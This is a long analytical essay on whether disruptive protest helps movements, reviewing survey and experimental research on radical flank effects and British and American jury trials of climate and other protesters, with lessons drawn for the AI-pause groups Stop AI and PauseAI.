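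Ozden's research group, Social Change Lab, had found less change in an earlier survey around Just Stop Oil's protests. *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn’t lead to a loss* reports no statistically significant change in people's concern about the climate or their support for the group's goals or for more fossil fuel extraction. People said they were slightly more likely to take climate action, but this result fell short of the usual standard of significance. The researchers thought Russia's invasion of Ukraine had crowded the protests out of the news, a risk that protesters who rely on publicity always run and can do little about.

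### Experiments on moderate groups

Experiments avoid the problem of other events in the news, because researchers decide at random who reads about which protest. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants supported a moderate group more when the same movement also had a radical group. The researchers' explanation is that a group that holds rallies looks less radical next to people who destroy property, and observers find it easier to identify with.

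The researchers also separated what the radical group wanted from how it behaved. Radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence, produced the effect, and a radical agenda did not. This is unhelpful for Stop AI, which combines radical demands with fairly mild tactics. On this evidence, its demands would not make PauseAI look more reasonable, and sitting down in front of a door may be too mild to do so. (Violence might produce a stronger contrast, but an experiment on opinions of moderate groups leaves out most of what violence would cost a movement, let alone its victims.)

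Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, got less consistent results when they gave people fake newspaper articles about protests. In one experiment, 485 people read about protests over a British university's cuts to its sustainable catering, and a radical flank increased support for the moderates. In another, 455 people read about an American campaign against fracking, and a radical flank reduced support for the radicals but did not increase support for the moderates. People who sympathized with the cause reacted more strongly to the choice of tactics.

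### The activist's dilemma

Two of the researchers behind the 2022 experiments had co-written an earlier paper, *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020). It reports six experiments on protests that observers see as harmful, highly disruptive or both, such as blocking a highway or vandalizing property. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to Psyciencia. People supported a movement less when it used such tactics, and this held for causes as different as animal rights and opposition to abortion. According to the paper's abstract, they also supported the cause itself less, largely regardless of what they had thought about it before.

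In the last three experiments, Feinberg and colleagues traced how this happens. Observers judged the protest immoral, felt less emotional connection to the protesters and so identified less with the movement. Activists therefore face a dilemma, because the actions that bring a movement attention also tend to lose it support. They may not foresee the loss of support. In experiments for an earlier version of the paper, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, activists expected extreme tactics to win the public over.

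Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objected that the experiments leave out the main advantage of disruption, which is that far more people hear about a disruptive protest than a polite one. In the experiments, every participant reads about a protest. Suppose a lawful march reaches 1 percent of the public and raises support among them by 2 percentage points, while a disruptive protest reaches 50 percent and raises support among them by half a point. The march then adds 0.02 points to national support, and the disruptive protest adds 0.25.

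This is a good objection, but it works only if the disruptive protest raises support at least slightly among the people who hear about it. If it lowers their support by half a point, national support falls by 0.25 points, and more coverage makes the drop larger. So it matters a great deal how a disruptive protest compares with no protest.

The experiment in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* included that comparison, and the result counts against Ozden's argument. Compared with a control group, people who read about tactics such as blocking public transportation and damaging infrastructure were less supportive of the activists, less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of policies such as a carbon tax. The drop was larger for more extreme tactics. The researchers also found no evidence that the tactics increased support for a more moderate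 group.

A newer study is more encouraging for protesters. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments by Nylund and colleagues, one with 178 Australian psychology students and one with 511 British adults. Participants read about either a peaceful rally with placards or activists who blockaded and spray-painted property. The extreme tactics made people think worse of the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that they reduced support for the wider climate movement or for climate action.

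The samples are too small to rule out a modest loss. If half the British participants read about each kind of protest, the study had only about an even chance of detecting a difference of 0.17 standard deviations, roughly the size of the rise in environmental concern around Extinction Rebellion's 2019 protest.

### Protesters, causes and moderates

The table compares the results. A dash means that the outcome was not a main result of the research.

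| Research | View of the protesters | Support for the cause | Support for moderates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Just Stop Oil survey | – | No clear change | – |
| M25 survey | – | Rose, for unclear reasons | Rose with awareness of Just Stop Oil |
| Simpson and colleagues | – | – | Rose |
| Dasch and colleagues | Fell in one of two experiments | – | Rose in one of two experiments |
| Feinberg and colleagues | Fell | Fell | – |
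| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | Fell | Fell | No clear change |
| Nylund and colleagues | Fell | No clear change | – |

Most of these results can be true at once. A person can dislike the people who block a road, keep the same opinion about oil and think better of Friends of the Earth. The 2020 and 2022 experiments don't contradict each other, because in the first people judged the movement that had used the extreme tactics, and in the second they judged a separate group that had not. Some of the support that the radicals lose may go to the moderates if people can tell the groups apart, but otherwise everyone in the movement probably shares the blame.

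The studies disagree mainly about whether disruptive protest reduces support for the protesters' cause. Two sets of experiments found that it does, while Nylund's experiments and the earlier Just Stop Oil survey found no clear change. Experiments measure people's reactions to a description of a protest, often within minutes, whereas people in a survey have had days or weeks to calm down. They may also have held their opinions on climate change for years, so that one more protest makes little difference.

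How journalists describe a protest probably affects public opinion too. A University of Hamburg researcher interviewed for Climate Matters' *Study of the month* thought it very likely that hostile language in the media, especially right-wing media, had shaped how people saw radical climate groups. Testori (2026), in *Do Words Matter?*, still describes the effectiveness of both moderate and radical climate tactics as uncertain.

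There is strong evidence that disruptive protests make people like the protesters less, and it is hard to dispute that they attract attention. The evidence that they help moderate groups is decent but inconsistent. None of this research shows that disruption persuades people who disagreed with the protesters about the issue itself.

### Whether AI protesters can expect the same

Just Stop Oil could be disliked without losing support for its cause, because most of the British public already accepted that climate change was real, and more people supported than opposed an end to new licenses. A driver stuck behind a slow march might resent the marchers without changing those views. Extinction risk from AI is less familiar and more disputed. For many people, a blockade may be the first thing they hear about it, and they may judge the argument by the people making it. The finding that climate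 opinions hardly changed is therefore little reassurance for Stop AI.

But attention is worth more to a movement that few people have heard of. Feinberg and colleagues suggested that a movement with a low profile might use more extreme action at first, then become more moderate to keep and build support. Stop AI did roughly this, perhaps by accident, when it stopped blocking doors and turned to lawful protests. The first stage only works if it gets the movement noticed. Just Stop Oil became a household name through hundreds of arrests and by targeting some of the most famous objects in Britain, whereas blocking an office door in San Francisco is more like the oil tanker protest that nobody reported on.

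Moderate groups also need to be well known to gain support from disruptive protests. Friends of the Earth had campaigned in Britain for half a century before the gantry protests, so people who wanted a more respectable way to support climate action already knew of it. PauseAI is the obvious equivalent, but it is only a few years old and far less well known. Researchers running an experiment tell participants about both groups, whereas a news report about a blockade may mention only the group responsible, leaving some readers unaware that there is a moderate group they could prefer.

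Novara Media's *Goodbye to Just Stop Oil. Or Is It?* suggests that Extinction Rebellion could stop seeking arrests in 2023 because Just Stop Oil, which had many of the same people, was still seeking them. Both groups were well known by then, and each could leave part of the work to the other. PauseAI and Stop AI have a similar division of labor in principle, but most of the public would first have to learn that they are different organizations.

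## British juries and climate protesters

On 15 April 2019, while most Extinction Rebellion supporters in London were sitting in roads, a few went to Shell's headquarters, sprayed graffiti on the building and smashed windows. The damage came to more than £25,000, well over the £5,000 below which magistrates try criminal damage themselves, so the protesters could have a jury. Six of them stood trial at Southwark Crown Court in April 2021.

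The judge, Gregory Perrins, told the jurors that five of the six had no defense in law, even if their actions were "morally justified". The jurors asked to see a copy of the oath they had taken. They deliberated for just over seven hours and acquitted all six, according to BBC News' *Extinction Rebellion*. Jury nullification is usually hard to tell from ordinary doubt about the evidence, but little besides nullification could explain the acquittal of the five who had no defense in law.

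### What the jurors heard

Perrins had ruled out the necessity defense from the start, but he let the defendants give evidence about their motives, according to InforMEA. They also represented themselves, so they could speak to the jury directly. Real Media, an outlet sympathetic to the protesters, reported that they described the science of climate change and accused Shell of hiding information and lobbying against regulation. The jurors therefore heard much of the evidence that a necessity defense would have included, though it had no legal bearing on their verdict.

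The sixth defendant, James "Sid" Saunders, did have a defense. He said he honestly believed that Shell's employees and shareholders would have consented to the damage. Other climate protesters who broke windows or threw paint used the same defense, which relied on the wording of a 1971 law.

The day before the Shell verdict, nine women from Extinction Rebellion broke windows at HSBC's London headquarters with hammers and chisels. The Guardian put the damage at £500,000. The women's trial in late 2023 lasted three weeks, and the jury acquitted them after two hours of deliberation, according to Extinction Rebellion's *Jury finds women who broke HSBC windows ‘not guilty’* (2023).

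One of the nine, Clare Farrell, described the trial to Smith (2023) in *Extinction Rebellion co-founder Clare Farrell on smashing up HSBC bank*. The judge let the women testify about three defenses: necessity, the protection of other property, and consent. He withdrew the first two at the end, after the jurors had heard the testimony. Farrell dismissed her lawyer just before the closing speeches so she could give her own. By her account, the prosecution did not dispute how dangerous climate change is.

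Farrell thought the women had been lucky in their judge. She warned that others who had done "basically the same thing" at a different bank would soon face a judge who had already jailed people for talking about climate change. She almost certainly meant five women who had broken windows at JPMorgan's European headquarters. A jury convicted them, and that judge, Silas Reid, jailed Amy Pritchard for ten months and gave the other four suspended sentences, according to Extinction Rebellion's *Women who broke glass at JPMorgan sentenced* (2024).

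The consent defense had also failed before. In 2022 a group of women who had broken windows at Barclays argued that its staff would have consented if fully informed. The Jersey Evening Post reported that the jury convicted them.

### Jailed for mentioning climate change

Reid was known for how he handled the trials that followed Insulate Britain's 2021 roadblocks. The defendants were usually charged with public nuisance, and he forbade them to tell jurors about the climate crisis, insulation or fuel poverty (being unable to afford to heat a home). In his view, the jurors had to decide whether the defendants had unlawfully obstructed the public, and the defendants' reasons were irrelevant.

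David Nixon, a care worker, ignored the ban in his closing speech in early 2023. Reid cleared the court and told the jurors to disregard what they had heard. After they convicted Nixon, Reid jailed him for eight weeks for contempt of court. Ekklesia reported that Nixon had refused to apologize.

A few weeks later Pritchard and Giovanna Lewis, a town councillor, did the same thing at their own trial. They had chosen a jury over a magistrate. This time the jurors could not agree on a verdict, but Reid jailed both women for seven weeks. He told them they had tried either to "manipulate" the jurors into acquitting people the jurors were sure were guilty or to continue their protest in the courtroom, according to ITV News' *Insulate Britain protesters jailed for seven weeks for mentioning climate change* (2023). Lewis replied that she was astonished a British judge would want to criminalize the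 words "fuel poverty or climate crisis".

Strictly speaking, Reid jailed them for disobeying an order, and he had good reasons to set some limit on what defendants tell jurors about their motives. A judge who lets climate protesters explain why they blocked a road would find it hard to refuse the same to people who block abortion clinics, and each trial could become a debate about policy that jurors have no power to settle. Good Law Project, a legal campaign group that supported the women's appeal, called the approach "draconian" and argued that protesters should be able to tell a jury why they acted.

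Its objection to the punishment is stronger than its objection to the rule. Reid could tell jurors to ignore a forbidden speech, as he did with Nixon's. He presumably also wanted to deter such speeches because jurors can't forget them on command. But seven weeks is a long prison term for a few sentences about the climate.

The ban also affected verdicts less than one might expect. In December 2022, a jury had unanimously acquitted three other people who took part in the same roadblock as Pritchard and Lewis, despite a similar ban, Real Media reported. Those jurors could probably infer the protesters' motive from their group's name, Insulate Britain.

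### Trudi Warner's sign

On 27 March 2023, another Insulate Britain trial was about to start in Reid's court. Trudi Warner, a retired social worker, stood outside the jurors' entrance for about half an hour with a handwritten sign saying they had "an absolute right to acquit a defendant according to your conscience". The next day Reid told the jury that the people behind such signs were wrong about the law.

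The Solicitor General, one of the government's senior lawyers, asked the High Court for permission to bring contempt proceedings against Warner, claiming that she had confronted jurors and encouraged them to disobey the judge. Saini (2024) refused permission in *HM Solicitor General v Warner*. After watching the security footage, he thought Warner had been "strikingly unobtrusive" and in essence "a human billboard". She had told jurors about a power they have without urging them to use it. A plaque at the Old Bailey, London's best-known criminal court, carries much the same message in honor of the jury that defied a judge in 1670.

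Saini called jury equity an established principle of English law, but noted that nobody taking part in a trial may tell the jurors about it or ask them to apply it. A juror can therefore learn of the power from a plaque or a stranger on the pavement, but not from the defendant whose liberty depends on it. Saini thought that if the government disliked jury equity, it should go to Parliament.

The government appealed, then dropped the case in August 2024, after Labour took office. By then, hundreds of people had stood outside courts around the country with signs like Warner's. Reid's rulings had given the climate movement a second cause, the rights of juries, which was easy to join because people only had to hold a sign.

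### The consent defense

Under the Criminal Damage Act 1971, a person has a lawful excuse for damaging property if she honestly believes the owner would have consented had the owner known of the damage "and its circumstances". The belief doesn't have to be reasonable. The usual example is a stranger who breaks a car window on a hot day to free a child locked inside, sure that the owner would agree. In a 1981 case, the High Court quashed the conviction of a drunk woman who had broken a window to get into a house she mistook for a friend's.

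Climate protesters argued that the owner of a bank or an oil company would also have agreed to the damage after learning how serious climate change was. The courts tested this argument in the case of a woman they call C. In 2020 she and other members of an offshoot of Extinction Rebellion attacked the offices of four charities and four political parties with pink paint, including Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the Green Party, for not doing enough about climate change. C told the jury that if people there had been "emotionally engaged", they would have consented to "a bit of pink paint being thrown". The jury acquitted her in 2023.

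The Attorney General then asked the Court of Appeal to clarify the law for future trials. English law allows this after an acquittal, though the acquittal stands. C's acquittal led to a precedent against the protesters, whereas Stop AI had hoped that an acquittal would set one in its favor.

Carr (2024), the head of the judiciary in England and Wales, based her decision in *Attorney General's Reference On A Point Of Law No. 1 Of 2023* on the word "its". She held that the circumstances must belong to the damage and not to the defendant. They include the time, place and extent of the damage and the fact that it was part of a protest about climate change, but not the defendant's wider beliefs, the urgency of the cause or the need to publicize it. She concluded that evidence about the facts or effects of climate change was inadmissible under this defense.

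In Carr's car window example, breaking the window frees the child, so the urgency of the rescue is part of the circumstances. Paint on an office wall does nothing for the climate unless it persuades somebody, and Carr held that a defendant can't rely on consent they hope to win afterward through the damage. The American judges in *Schoon* made a similar distinction when they refused the necessity defense to people who break one law to protest another. Carr added that the defendant must have been sure the owner would consent, and that thinking the owner might or should consent isn't enough.

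C's lawyer had a reasonable objection. The defense depends on what the defendant honestly believed, and it is easier to accept that she believed Greenpeace would welcome pink paint after hearing what she thought Greenpeace would learn. Carr's reading of the statute is still more natural, because otherwise the defense would cover almost any damage by anyone confident enough in their own arguments.

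She also clearly disliked protesters using trials for publicity, and wrote that Parliament had not meant to give them "free rein to publicise their cause through the criminal courts". She quoted Lord Hoffmann, a senior judge who in 2006 had described "litigation as the continuation of protest by other means" and complained that it gave protesters a platform for addressing the media. Hoffmann wrote this twelve years before Extinction Rebellion existed, so judges were suspicious of the tactic well before the Shell verdict.

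In *Climate protests and juries*, the barrister Jegatheeswaran (2024) thought the ruling limited the defense but did not remove it. A judge may withdraw a defense from the jury only if no reasonable jury could accept it, and Carr told judges to be very cautious about doing so. But a defendant who can say little more than that she was protesting about climate change will struggle to convince a jury that a bank would have agreed to have its windows broken.

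### Prison for planning a protest

Four months after the consent ruling, five Just Stop Oil supporters received prison sentences for organizing the M25 protests of November 2022. Roger Hallam got five years, believed to be the longest sentence for nonviolent protest in British legal history, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. The other four got four years each. Hallam had not climbed a gantry himself. The main evidence was a recording of an online meeting, made by a Sun journalist who had pretended to be interested in taking part. Judge Christopher Hehir said the meeting showed "how intricately planned the disruption was", according to The Independent's *Just Stop Oil founder jailed for record five years*. He had also ruled climate issues "irrelevant and inadmissible", according to Just Stop Oil's *Whole Truth Five sentenced to 4-5 years at Southwark Crown Court*.

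Two months later Hehir jailed the two women who had thrown soup at *Sunflowers*, one for two years and the other for 20 months. Index on Censorship's *Is jail time for Just Stop Oil protesters justified?* (2024) said they might deserve punishment for damaging the frame but argued that a fine or community service would have been enough. It also quoted Michel Forst, a United Nations expert on environmental defenders, who said the M25 sentences should "put all of us on high alert" about civil rights in Britain.

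Sixteen protesters appealed against their sentences, and in March 2025 six of them won reductions. The court cut Hallam's sentence to four years, those of two other M25 organizers to three years, and those of the last two to two and a half. Landmark Chambers, whose barrister represented Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace in the case, said the judges had found Hehir's M25 sentences "manifestly excessive" because he had not allowed for the protesters' conscientious motives. The court also confirmed that judges should sentence nonviolent protesters on normal principles, including deterrence, according to Climate Case Chart. Robert Jenrick, the Conservatives' justice spokesman, said the decision "undermines deterrence" and sends the wrong message, Newswav reported. Eleven of the protesters appealed to the Supreme Court, where the issue is whether prison disproportionately interfered with their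 rights to free expression and assembly, according to the court's *R v Hallam and others (Appellants)*.

### Paying for a trial

Protesters who use a trial as a platform can go to prison, and the clearest example is a case that ended in sentencing in May 2025. Police had arrested four Just Stop Oil supporters in Manchester before they reached the airport, where they planned to glue themselves to a taxiway. The jury convicted them of conspiring to cause a public nuisance, and the judge sentenced them to between 18 and 30 months.

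In *R v Daniel Knorr, Indigo Rumbelow, Margaret Reid, Ellah Ward*, MacAdam (2025) said that deterrence was particularly important in a case this serious. He reduced the sentences because the plan had failed and because the defendants had acted on sincere beliefs. He quoted a Just Stop Oil legal document that said "we are continuing our resistance into the courtroom" and explained that supporters did this by pleading not guilty. MacAdam concluded that the four had used a three-week trial to get publicity and contrasted them with people in the "long and honourable tradition" of civil disobedience, who admit breaking the law and accept the punishment.

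He insisted that he was not adding anything to their sentences for going to trial, which is a right. But English judges reduce a sentence by up to a third for an early guilty plea. Rumbelow, who got 30 months, might have got about 20 if she had pleaded guilty at once, so the platform may have cost her up to ten months of her sentence. Each defendant also had to pay £2,000 toward the prosecution's costs. Ward had already spent ten months in jail by the time of the sentencing, according to Index on Censorship's *Just Stop Oil climate protests feel the chill* (2025). Eleven of the group's supporters were in prison that summer, and its spokesperson Mel Carrington said that "all our most radical people are in prison". (A jury had just acquitted Carrington herself over a protest at Gatwick Airport.)

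One judge was more lenient in October 2025 with two women who had cut through a fence at Stansted Airport and sprayed two private jets with orange paint. They received suspended sentences of five months and six weeks. They had hoped to find Taylor Swift's jet, and one testified that media attention was "almost the main purpose". The judge reduced their sentences slightly because he accepted that they had acted out of conscience, and he also took their autism into account, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *The King v Jennifer Kowalski and Cole MacDonald*.

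### Protest trials in 2026

By 2026 climate protesters had very few legal defenses left, but juries could still acquit them. In July 2022, during a record heatwave, six doctors and nurses cracked eight panes of glass at JPMorgan's London offices, which cost more than £190,000 to replace. A judge withdrew all their defenses before their first trial in 2024, and the jury could not reach a verdict. At the retrial, the jury unanimously acquitted all six on 16 February 2026, according to Garden Court Chambers' *Extinction Rebellion medics unanimously acquitted despite defences being withdrawn* (2026).

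The prosecutor told those jurors that the case was about what the defendants had done to the windows and "not about why they did it". But the jurors heard a great deal about the defendants' reasons, including evidence about JPMorgan's fossil fuel investments, a leaked report by the bank's own economists and the health effects of heat (Ireland, 2026, *Doctors cleared of criminal damage*). The defendants argued that breaking the glass had been a side effect of trying to save lives, and one compared it to cracking a patient's ribs during CPR. Their reasons may have become relevant in this way because jurors had to decide what the defendants had intended. A defense lawyer also came about as close as a lawyer can to mentioning jury equity, by telling the jury that juries had historically been an "insurance" against vested interests.

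Fewer protesters may face juries because of a reform that has little to do with protest. To reduce a backlog of nearly 80,000 cases, the justice secretary, David Lammy, proposed in December 2025 that judges sitting alone should try many of the less serious cases that now go to juries, including most of those likely to lead to a sentence of three years or less. The government put a bill before Parliament in early 2026. Under the original proposal, a judge would probably have tried the six health workers without a jury, and Pritchard and Lewis could not have insisted on a jury either.

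### A platform that judges control

The table shows some of the trials in which climate protesters faced a jury, and whether the judge let them explain their reasons.

| Trial | Could the defendants explain their reasons? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shell windows, 2021 | Yes | Acquitted |
| Barclays windows, 2022 | Yes, through the consent defense | Convicted |
| Three Insulate Britain supporters, 2022 | No | Acquitted |
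| Pink paint, 2023 | Yes, through the consent defense | Acquitted |
| Nixon, 2023 | No, but he did | Convicted |
| Pritchard and Lewis, 2023 | No, but they did | No verdict |
| HSBC windows, 2023 | Yes | Acquitted |
| M25 organizers, 2024 | No | Convicted |
| Manchester Airport, 2025 | Yes | Four convicted, one acquitted |
| Stansted jets, 2025 | Yes | Convicted |
| Health workers at JPMorgan, 2026 | Yes | Acquitted |

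Juries acquitted some defendants and convicted others, whether or not the defendants could explain themselves. The sample is small, and acquittals are more likely to make the news than convictions, so the table can't show how much an explanation helps. Jurors may be more forgiving of damage to a bank than of disruption to drivers or vacationers, though the Barclays and Stansted cases don't fit that pattern. If jurors do make that distinction, it slightly favors protesters who block the doors of an AI company.

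Opinion polls are a better guide to what the public thinks than Farrell's acquittal, which she took as proof that the public agreed with her. Her jurors had listened to nine committed women for much of three weeks, which few members of the public will ever do, and the prosecution did not dispute the climate science.

The acquittals brought attention, but they were also one reason the Attorney General went to the Court of Appeal. Protesters had begun using the consent defense, some had won with it, and judges were handling it inconsistently. Even before the court ruled, defendants' ability to use a trial as a platform depended on the judge, whom a movement can't choose.

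The press then began to cover the silencing of the defendants. Saini cited articles in the Times, the Guardian and openDemocracy as evidence of serious public debate about the Insulate Britain trials. National news programs reported what a councillor from Dorset said in court about fuel poverty because a judge sent her to prison for saying it. But the debate was mostly about free speech and juries, and much less about insulating houses.

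AI protesters would have a harder time under the same rules. British jurors already knew about climate change, so they could work out what the defendants were worried about even if they heard no evidence on it. Jurors who hear only that people sat in front of an office door in San Francisco are unlikely to guess that the protesters were trying to prevent human extinction. If a judge allowed evidence about the danger from AI, a prosecutor could call respected computer scientists to say that it is exaggerated.

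## American juries and climate protesters

British judges have steadily narrowed what climate protesters can tell a jury. American judges disagree more, partly because each state has its own version of the necessity defense. Some American juries have therefore heard much more than others in similar cases about why the defendants acted. Comparing their verdicts gives a rough idea of whether hearing those reasons affects the outcome.

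### The valve turners

On 11 October 2016, climate activists in Washington, Minnesota, North Dakota and Montana shut valves on pipelines that carry oil from the Canadian tar sands. Producing this oil causes more emissions per barrel than producing most other oil. The activists phoned the pipeline companies first so that operators could shut the lines down safely. Democracy Now! (2018) reported ten arrests.

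The valve turners, as they became known, hoped to argue necessity at trial, but only the Minnesota judge let them. MPR News (2017) reported that a North Dakota judge barred the defense for Michael Foster, who had targeted the Keystone pipeline, and that he faced up to 21 years in prison after his conviction. He was sentenced to one year. According to the Star Tribune, courts in the other three states convicted four men of felonies.

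### Ken Ward's two juries

Ken Ward cut a padlock at a Kinder Morgan site in Burlington, Washington, closed the valve and left sunflowers on it. He admitted all this and wanted to call eight expert witnesses, but the trial judge excluded all evidence of necessity. Ward could still describe his purpose in his own testimony, and he said he had been trying "to avoid cataclysmic climate change".

The first jury could not agree on a verdict. Prosecutors tried the protester again under the same restriction, and the second jury convicted him of burglary but could not agree on a sabotage charge. The restriction therefore can't explain why the juries reached different results.

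A hung jury is also weaker evidence of public sympathy than it sounds, because one holdout is enough. If only one person in ten would refuse to convict a particular protester, about 72 percent of twelve-person juries would include at least one such person. Fewer than that would hang, because jurors persuade each other, but a movement can get hung juries even when most of the public is against it.

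### The appeal

Ward appealed, and in *State Of Washington v. Kenneth A. Ward* (2019), the Washington Court of Appeals held that excluding his evidence had violated his constitutional right to present a defense. It ordered a new trial. Washington's test for necessity has four parts and, unlike California's, does not list an emergency as one of them. The judges considered whether a jury could reasonably find that Ward had met the test, reading his evidence in the light most favorable to him, but did not decide whether he had met it.

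Ward had offered testimony from three climate scientists, including James Hansen, formerly of NASA, to show that the harm from climate change outweighed the loss of a few locks and some inconvenience to Kinder Morgan's employees. He could also cite more than 40 years of environmental work, most of which he said had failed, as evidence that he had no reasonable legal alternative. The judges thought a history of futile attempts could show that an alternative was not reasonable. Three other experts would have testified that civil disobedience works or that the fossil fuel industry's political influence makes the usual legal routes hopeless.

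Prosecutors argued that Ward really wanted to advertise a political debate. The judges agreed that a court may exclude evidence meant only to encourage jury nullification, and said Ward's evidence would fit that description if his act had been purely symbolic. They wrote that if he had been protesting only global warming as a whole, closing one valve would have had too small an effect to be more than symbolic. But he had also named narrower harms, including the particular dangers of tar sands oil, and he had physically stopped some of that oil.

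This is more generous than the federal ruling in *Schoon*, but it would not obviously help someone who blocks an AI company's door. Ward could identify the oil he stopped, whereas a protester who closes an office for an hour to prevent extinction is much closer to the judges' example of a symbolic act. That protester would do better to name a narrower harm that the blockade reduces. Stop AI also blocked its first road in the year it was founded, so it had nothing like the 40 years Ward had spent trying alternatives that failed.

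A different division of the Washington Court of Appeals soon disagreed. In *State of Washington v. Spokane County Dist. Court*, it ruled against George Taylor, a minister who had stood on railroad tracks to protest oil and coal trains. The Washington Supreme Court took up the conflict in *State v. Spokane County Dist. Court & Reverend George Taylor* (2021), which concerned when a protester has no reasonable legal alternative.

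### An acquittal that disappointed the defendants

The Minnesota case looked like the valve turners' best chance of a full trial on necessity. Annette Klapstein and Emily Johnston had cut chains at an Enbridge pipeline valve site while Ben Joldersma phoned in the warning. Judge Robert Tiffany ruled in October 2017 that they could argue necessity. Prosecutors appealed, but the Minnesota Court of Appeals dismissed the appeal and the state Supreme Court declined to review the case, according to the Climate Litigation Database.

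Tiffany then capped the number of experts at five and required them to testify in person. A few days before the trial in October 2018, he also struck the political scientists who would have testified about the lack of legal alternatives, according to the Climate Disobedience Center's *Reflections from the Minnesota Valve Tuners Trial*. The defendants still had to prove that element, but without the witnesses best able to help them. Democracy Now! reported that Tiffany had also barred Hansen and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben from testifying, while Vice reported that both were due to testify.

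On the second day, after the prosecution finished presenting its evidence, the defense asked for an acquittal, arguing that prosecutors hadn't proved any damage to the pipeline. Judge Tiffany agreed and acquitted all three defendants before the defense had called a witness. Johnston was glad about the ruling on damage but told Common Dreams (2018) she was "heartbroken" that jurors had not heard the experts.

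The defendants' own lawyers had asked for the ruling that took away their clients' platform. The request was understandable because the defendants faced felony charges, but it shows how a good legal defense can work against a good protest. One of the lawyers, Lauren Regan, told the Star Tribune that Enbridge had shut down the lines itself and that turning the valve was "largely symbolic". That helps to rebut a charge of damage, but under the reasoning of the Washington judges six months later, it would have weakened a necessity defense.

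### Two juries that heard the case

The Delta 5 came closer to the trial that Johnston wanted. In September 2014, these five activists blocked an oil train at a rail yard in Everett, Washington, while one of them sat on a tall tripod over the tracks. At their trial in January 2016, Judge Anthony Howard let them present evidence for a necessity defense. Jurors heard experts on climate change, health and the danger of oil trains, including the climate scientist Richard Gammon, whom Ward later tried to call as a witness.

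After hearing the evidence, Howard decided that the defendants had not shown they lacked legal alternatives, and he told the jurors not to consider necessity. They convicted the five of trespass and acquitted them of obstructing a train. Howard said the defendants were "part of the solution" to climate change. The trial worked about as well as a platform as any trial can, since the experts testified and apparently impressed the judge, but he still would not let the jury acquit on the basis of their testimony.

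In 2019, five members of Extinction Rebellion built a garden on railroad tracks serving Zenith Energy's oil terminal in Portland, Oregon, and prosecutors charged them with trespass. At their trial in February 2020, the judge also allowed the necessity defense, which Oregon calls "choice of evils". The jury could not agree on a verdict, though five of the six jurors favored acquittal.

That is the most encouraging result for the theory behind these trials. A five-to-one majority can't be explained by a single stubborn juror, and a trespass on railroad tracks is otherwise a simple case for the prosecution. But Portland is one of the most environmentally minded cities in the country, so those five jurors may not be typical of jurors elsewhere, and the protesters had inconvenienced hardly anyone but an oil company.

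In March 2018, a Massachusetts judge accepted a necessity defense from 13 people who had blocked construction of a gas pipeline in Boston and found them not guilty, according to the Sightline Institute. Prosecutors had reduced the charges to civil infractions shortly before the trial, so there was no jury.

### The Golden Gate Bridge trial

The longest recent test in San Francisco concerned Gaza. On 15 April 2024, protesters stopped their cars on the Golden Gate Bridge and linked their arms through pipes, blocking traffic into the city for four hours. They wanted the United States to stop supplying Israel with weapons and money. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins charged 26 people. Most of the cases were dismissed, often after the defendants completed a diversion program. Six people who had chained themselves together, and Sara Cantor, who had acted as a liaison with the police, went to trial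 in May 2026 on charges that included felony conspiracy. The six faced up to 14 years in prison and Cantor up to 15.

Jenkins asked Judge Teresa Caffese to ban the word "genocide" from the trial. Caffese allowed the word as evidence of what the protesters believed, but Local News Matters (2026) reported that she repeatedly told jurors that genocide was not an established legal fact. The defense proposed nine experts, including a genocide scholar, a surgeon who had worked in Gaza and two State Department employees. Caffese suggested she might allow one. "This is not the forum for a discussion or trial about foreign policy," she said, according to Mission Local.

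The defendants could explain themselves at length. Conrad de Jesus testified that he had marched and written to his representative without result. He said he saw an emergency because Israel was considering an attack on Rafah, where a million displaced people were sheltering. Cantor said she believed the protest "would save at least one life, for at least one day" (KQED, *Activists Defend Golden Gate Bridge Shutdown in Gaza War Protest Trial*, 2026).

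Caffese declined to instruct the jury on necessity, but defense lawyers still raised it, telling jurors it was enough that the protesters had believed the defense applied. Conspiracy requires an agreement to commit a crime, and people who honestly believe they are acting lawfully arguably haven't made one. The California Court of Appeal relied on a similar idea when it reversed two of Wayne Hsiung's convictions.

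On 2 July 2026 the jury convicted each defendant of six misdemeanors: four counts of false imprisonment for trapping commuters, one of obstructing a thoroughfare, and one of unlawful assembly. It also convicted Cantor of refusing to disperse. The jurors deadlocked on two other charges, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Golden Gate Bridge protesters found guilty on lesser charges* (2026). They split 10 to 2 for conviction on conspiracy and 11 to 1 for acquittal on trespass with intent to interfere with a business.

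The jury deadlocked on both charges, with two jurors opposing a conviction for conspiracy and eleven opposing one for trespass. Most of the difference is probably due to an extra argument the defense had against the trespass charge, that a public bridge is not a business. Sympathy for the motives the protesters described in their testimony was probably not decisive, because both charges depend on what a defendant intended and the two votes should then have been more alike. Wynd Kaufmyn, whom another San Francisco jury had convicted earlier in the year over the OpenAI blockade, could hardly have used the bridge argument, since OpenAI is a business.

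The testimony may still have mattered to the two jurors who held out on conspiracy. At the sentencing in August, prosecutors moved to dismiss that charge and the other deadlocked charge, which together could have added about ten years. David (2026), in *Golden Gate Bridge Palestine protesters were looking at over 5 years*, reported that each defendant got 30 days in jail, with an option to serve half of it, and six months' probation. Kaplan (2026), in *Felony charges dropped against Golden Gate Bridge protesters*, reported that they also received $1,000 fines.

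### Zoe Rosenberg's rescue

Zoe Rosenberg, a member of Direct Action Everywhere, used a fake badge and an earpiece to pass as a worker at a Petaluma Poultry plant in Sonoma County. She took four chickens and posted a video of it. At her trial in 2025, she admitted taking them but argued that she had not broken the law because she was rescuing them from cruelty. The company denied mistreating its birds.

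After a seven-week trial, the jury convicted her of felony conspiracy, trespass and other charges, according to the Associated Press' *Gen Z activist gets jail time for liberating chickens from Perdue plant* (2025). The judge sentenced her to two years' probation and 90 days in jail, 60 of which she could serve through alternatives such as house arrest. He also ordered her to stay away from the parent company's sites in the county.

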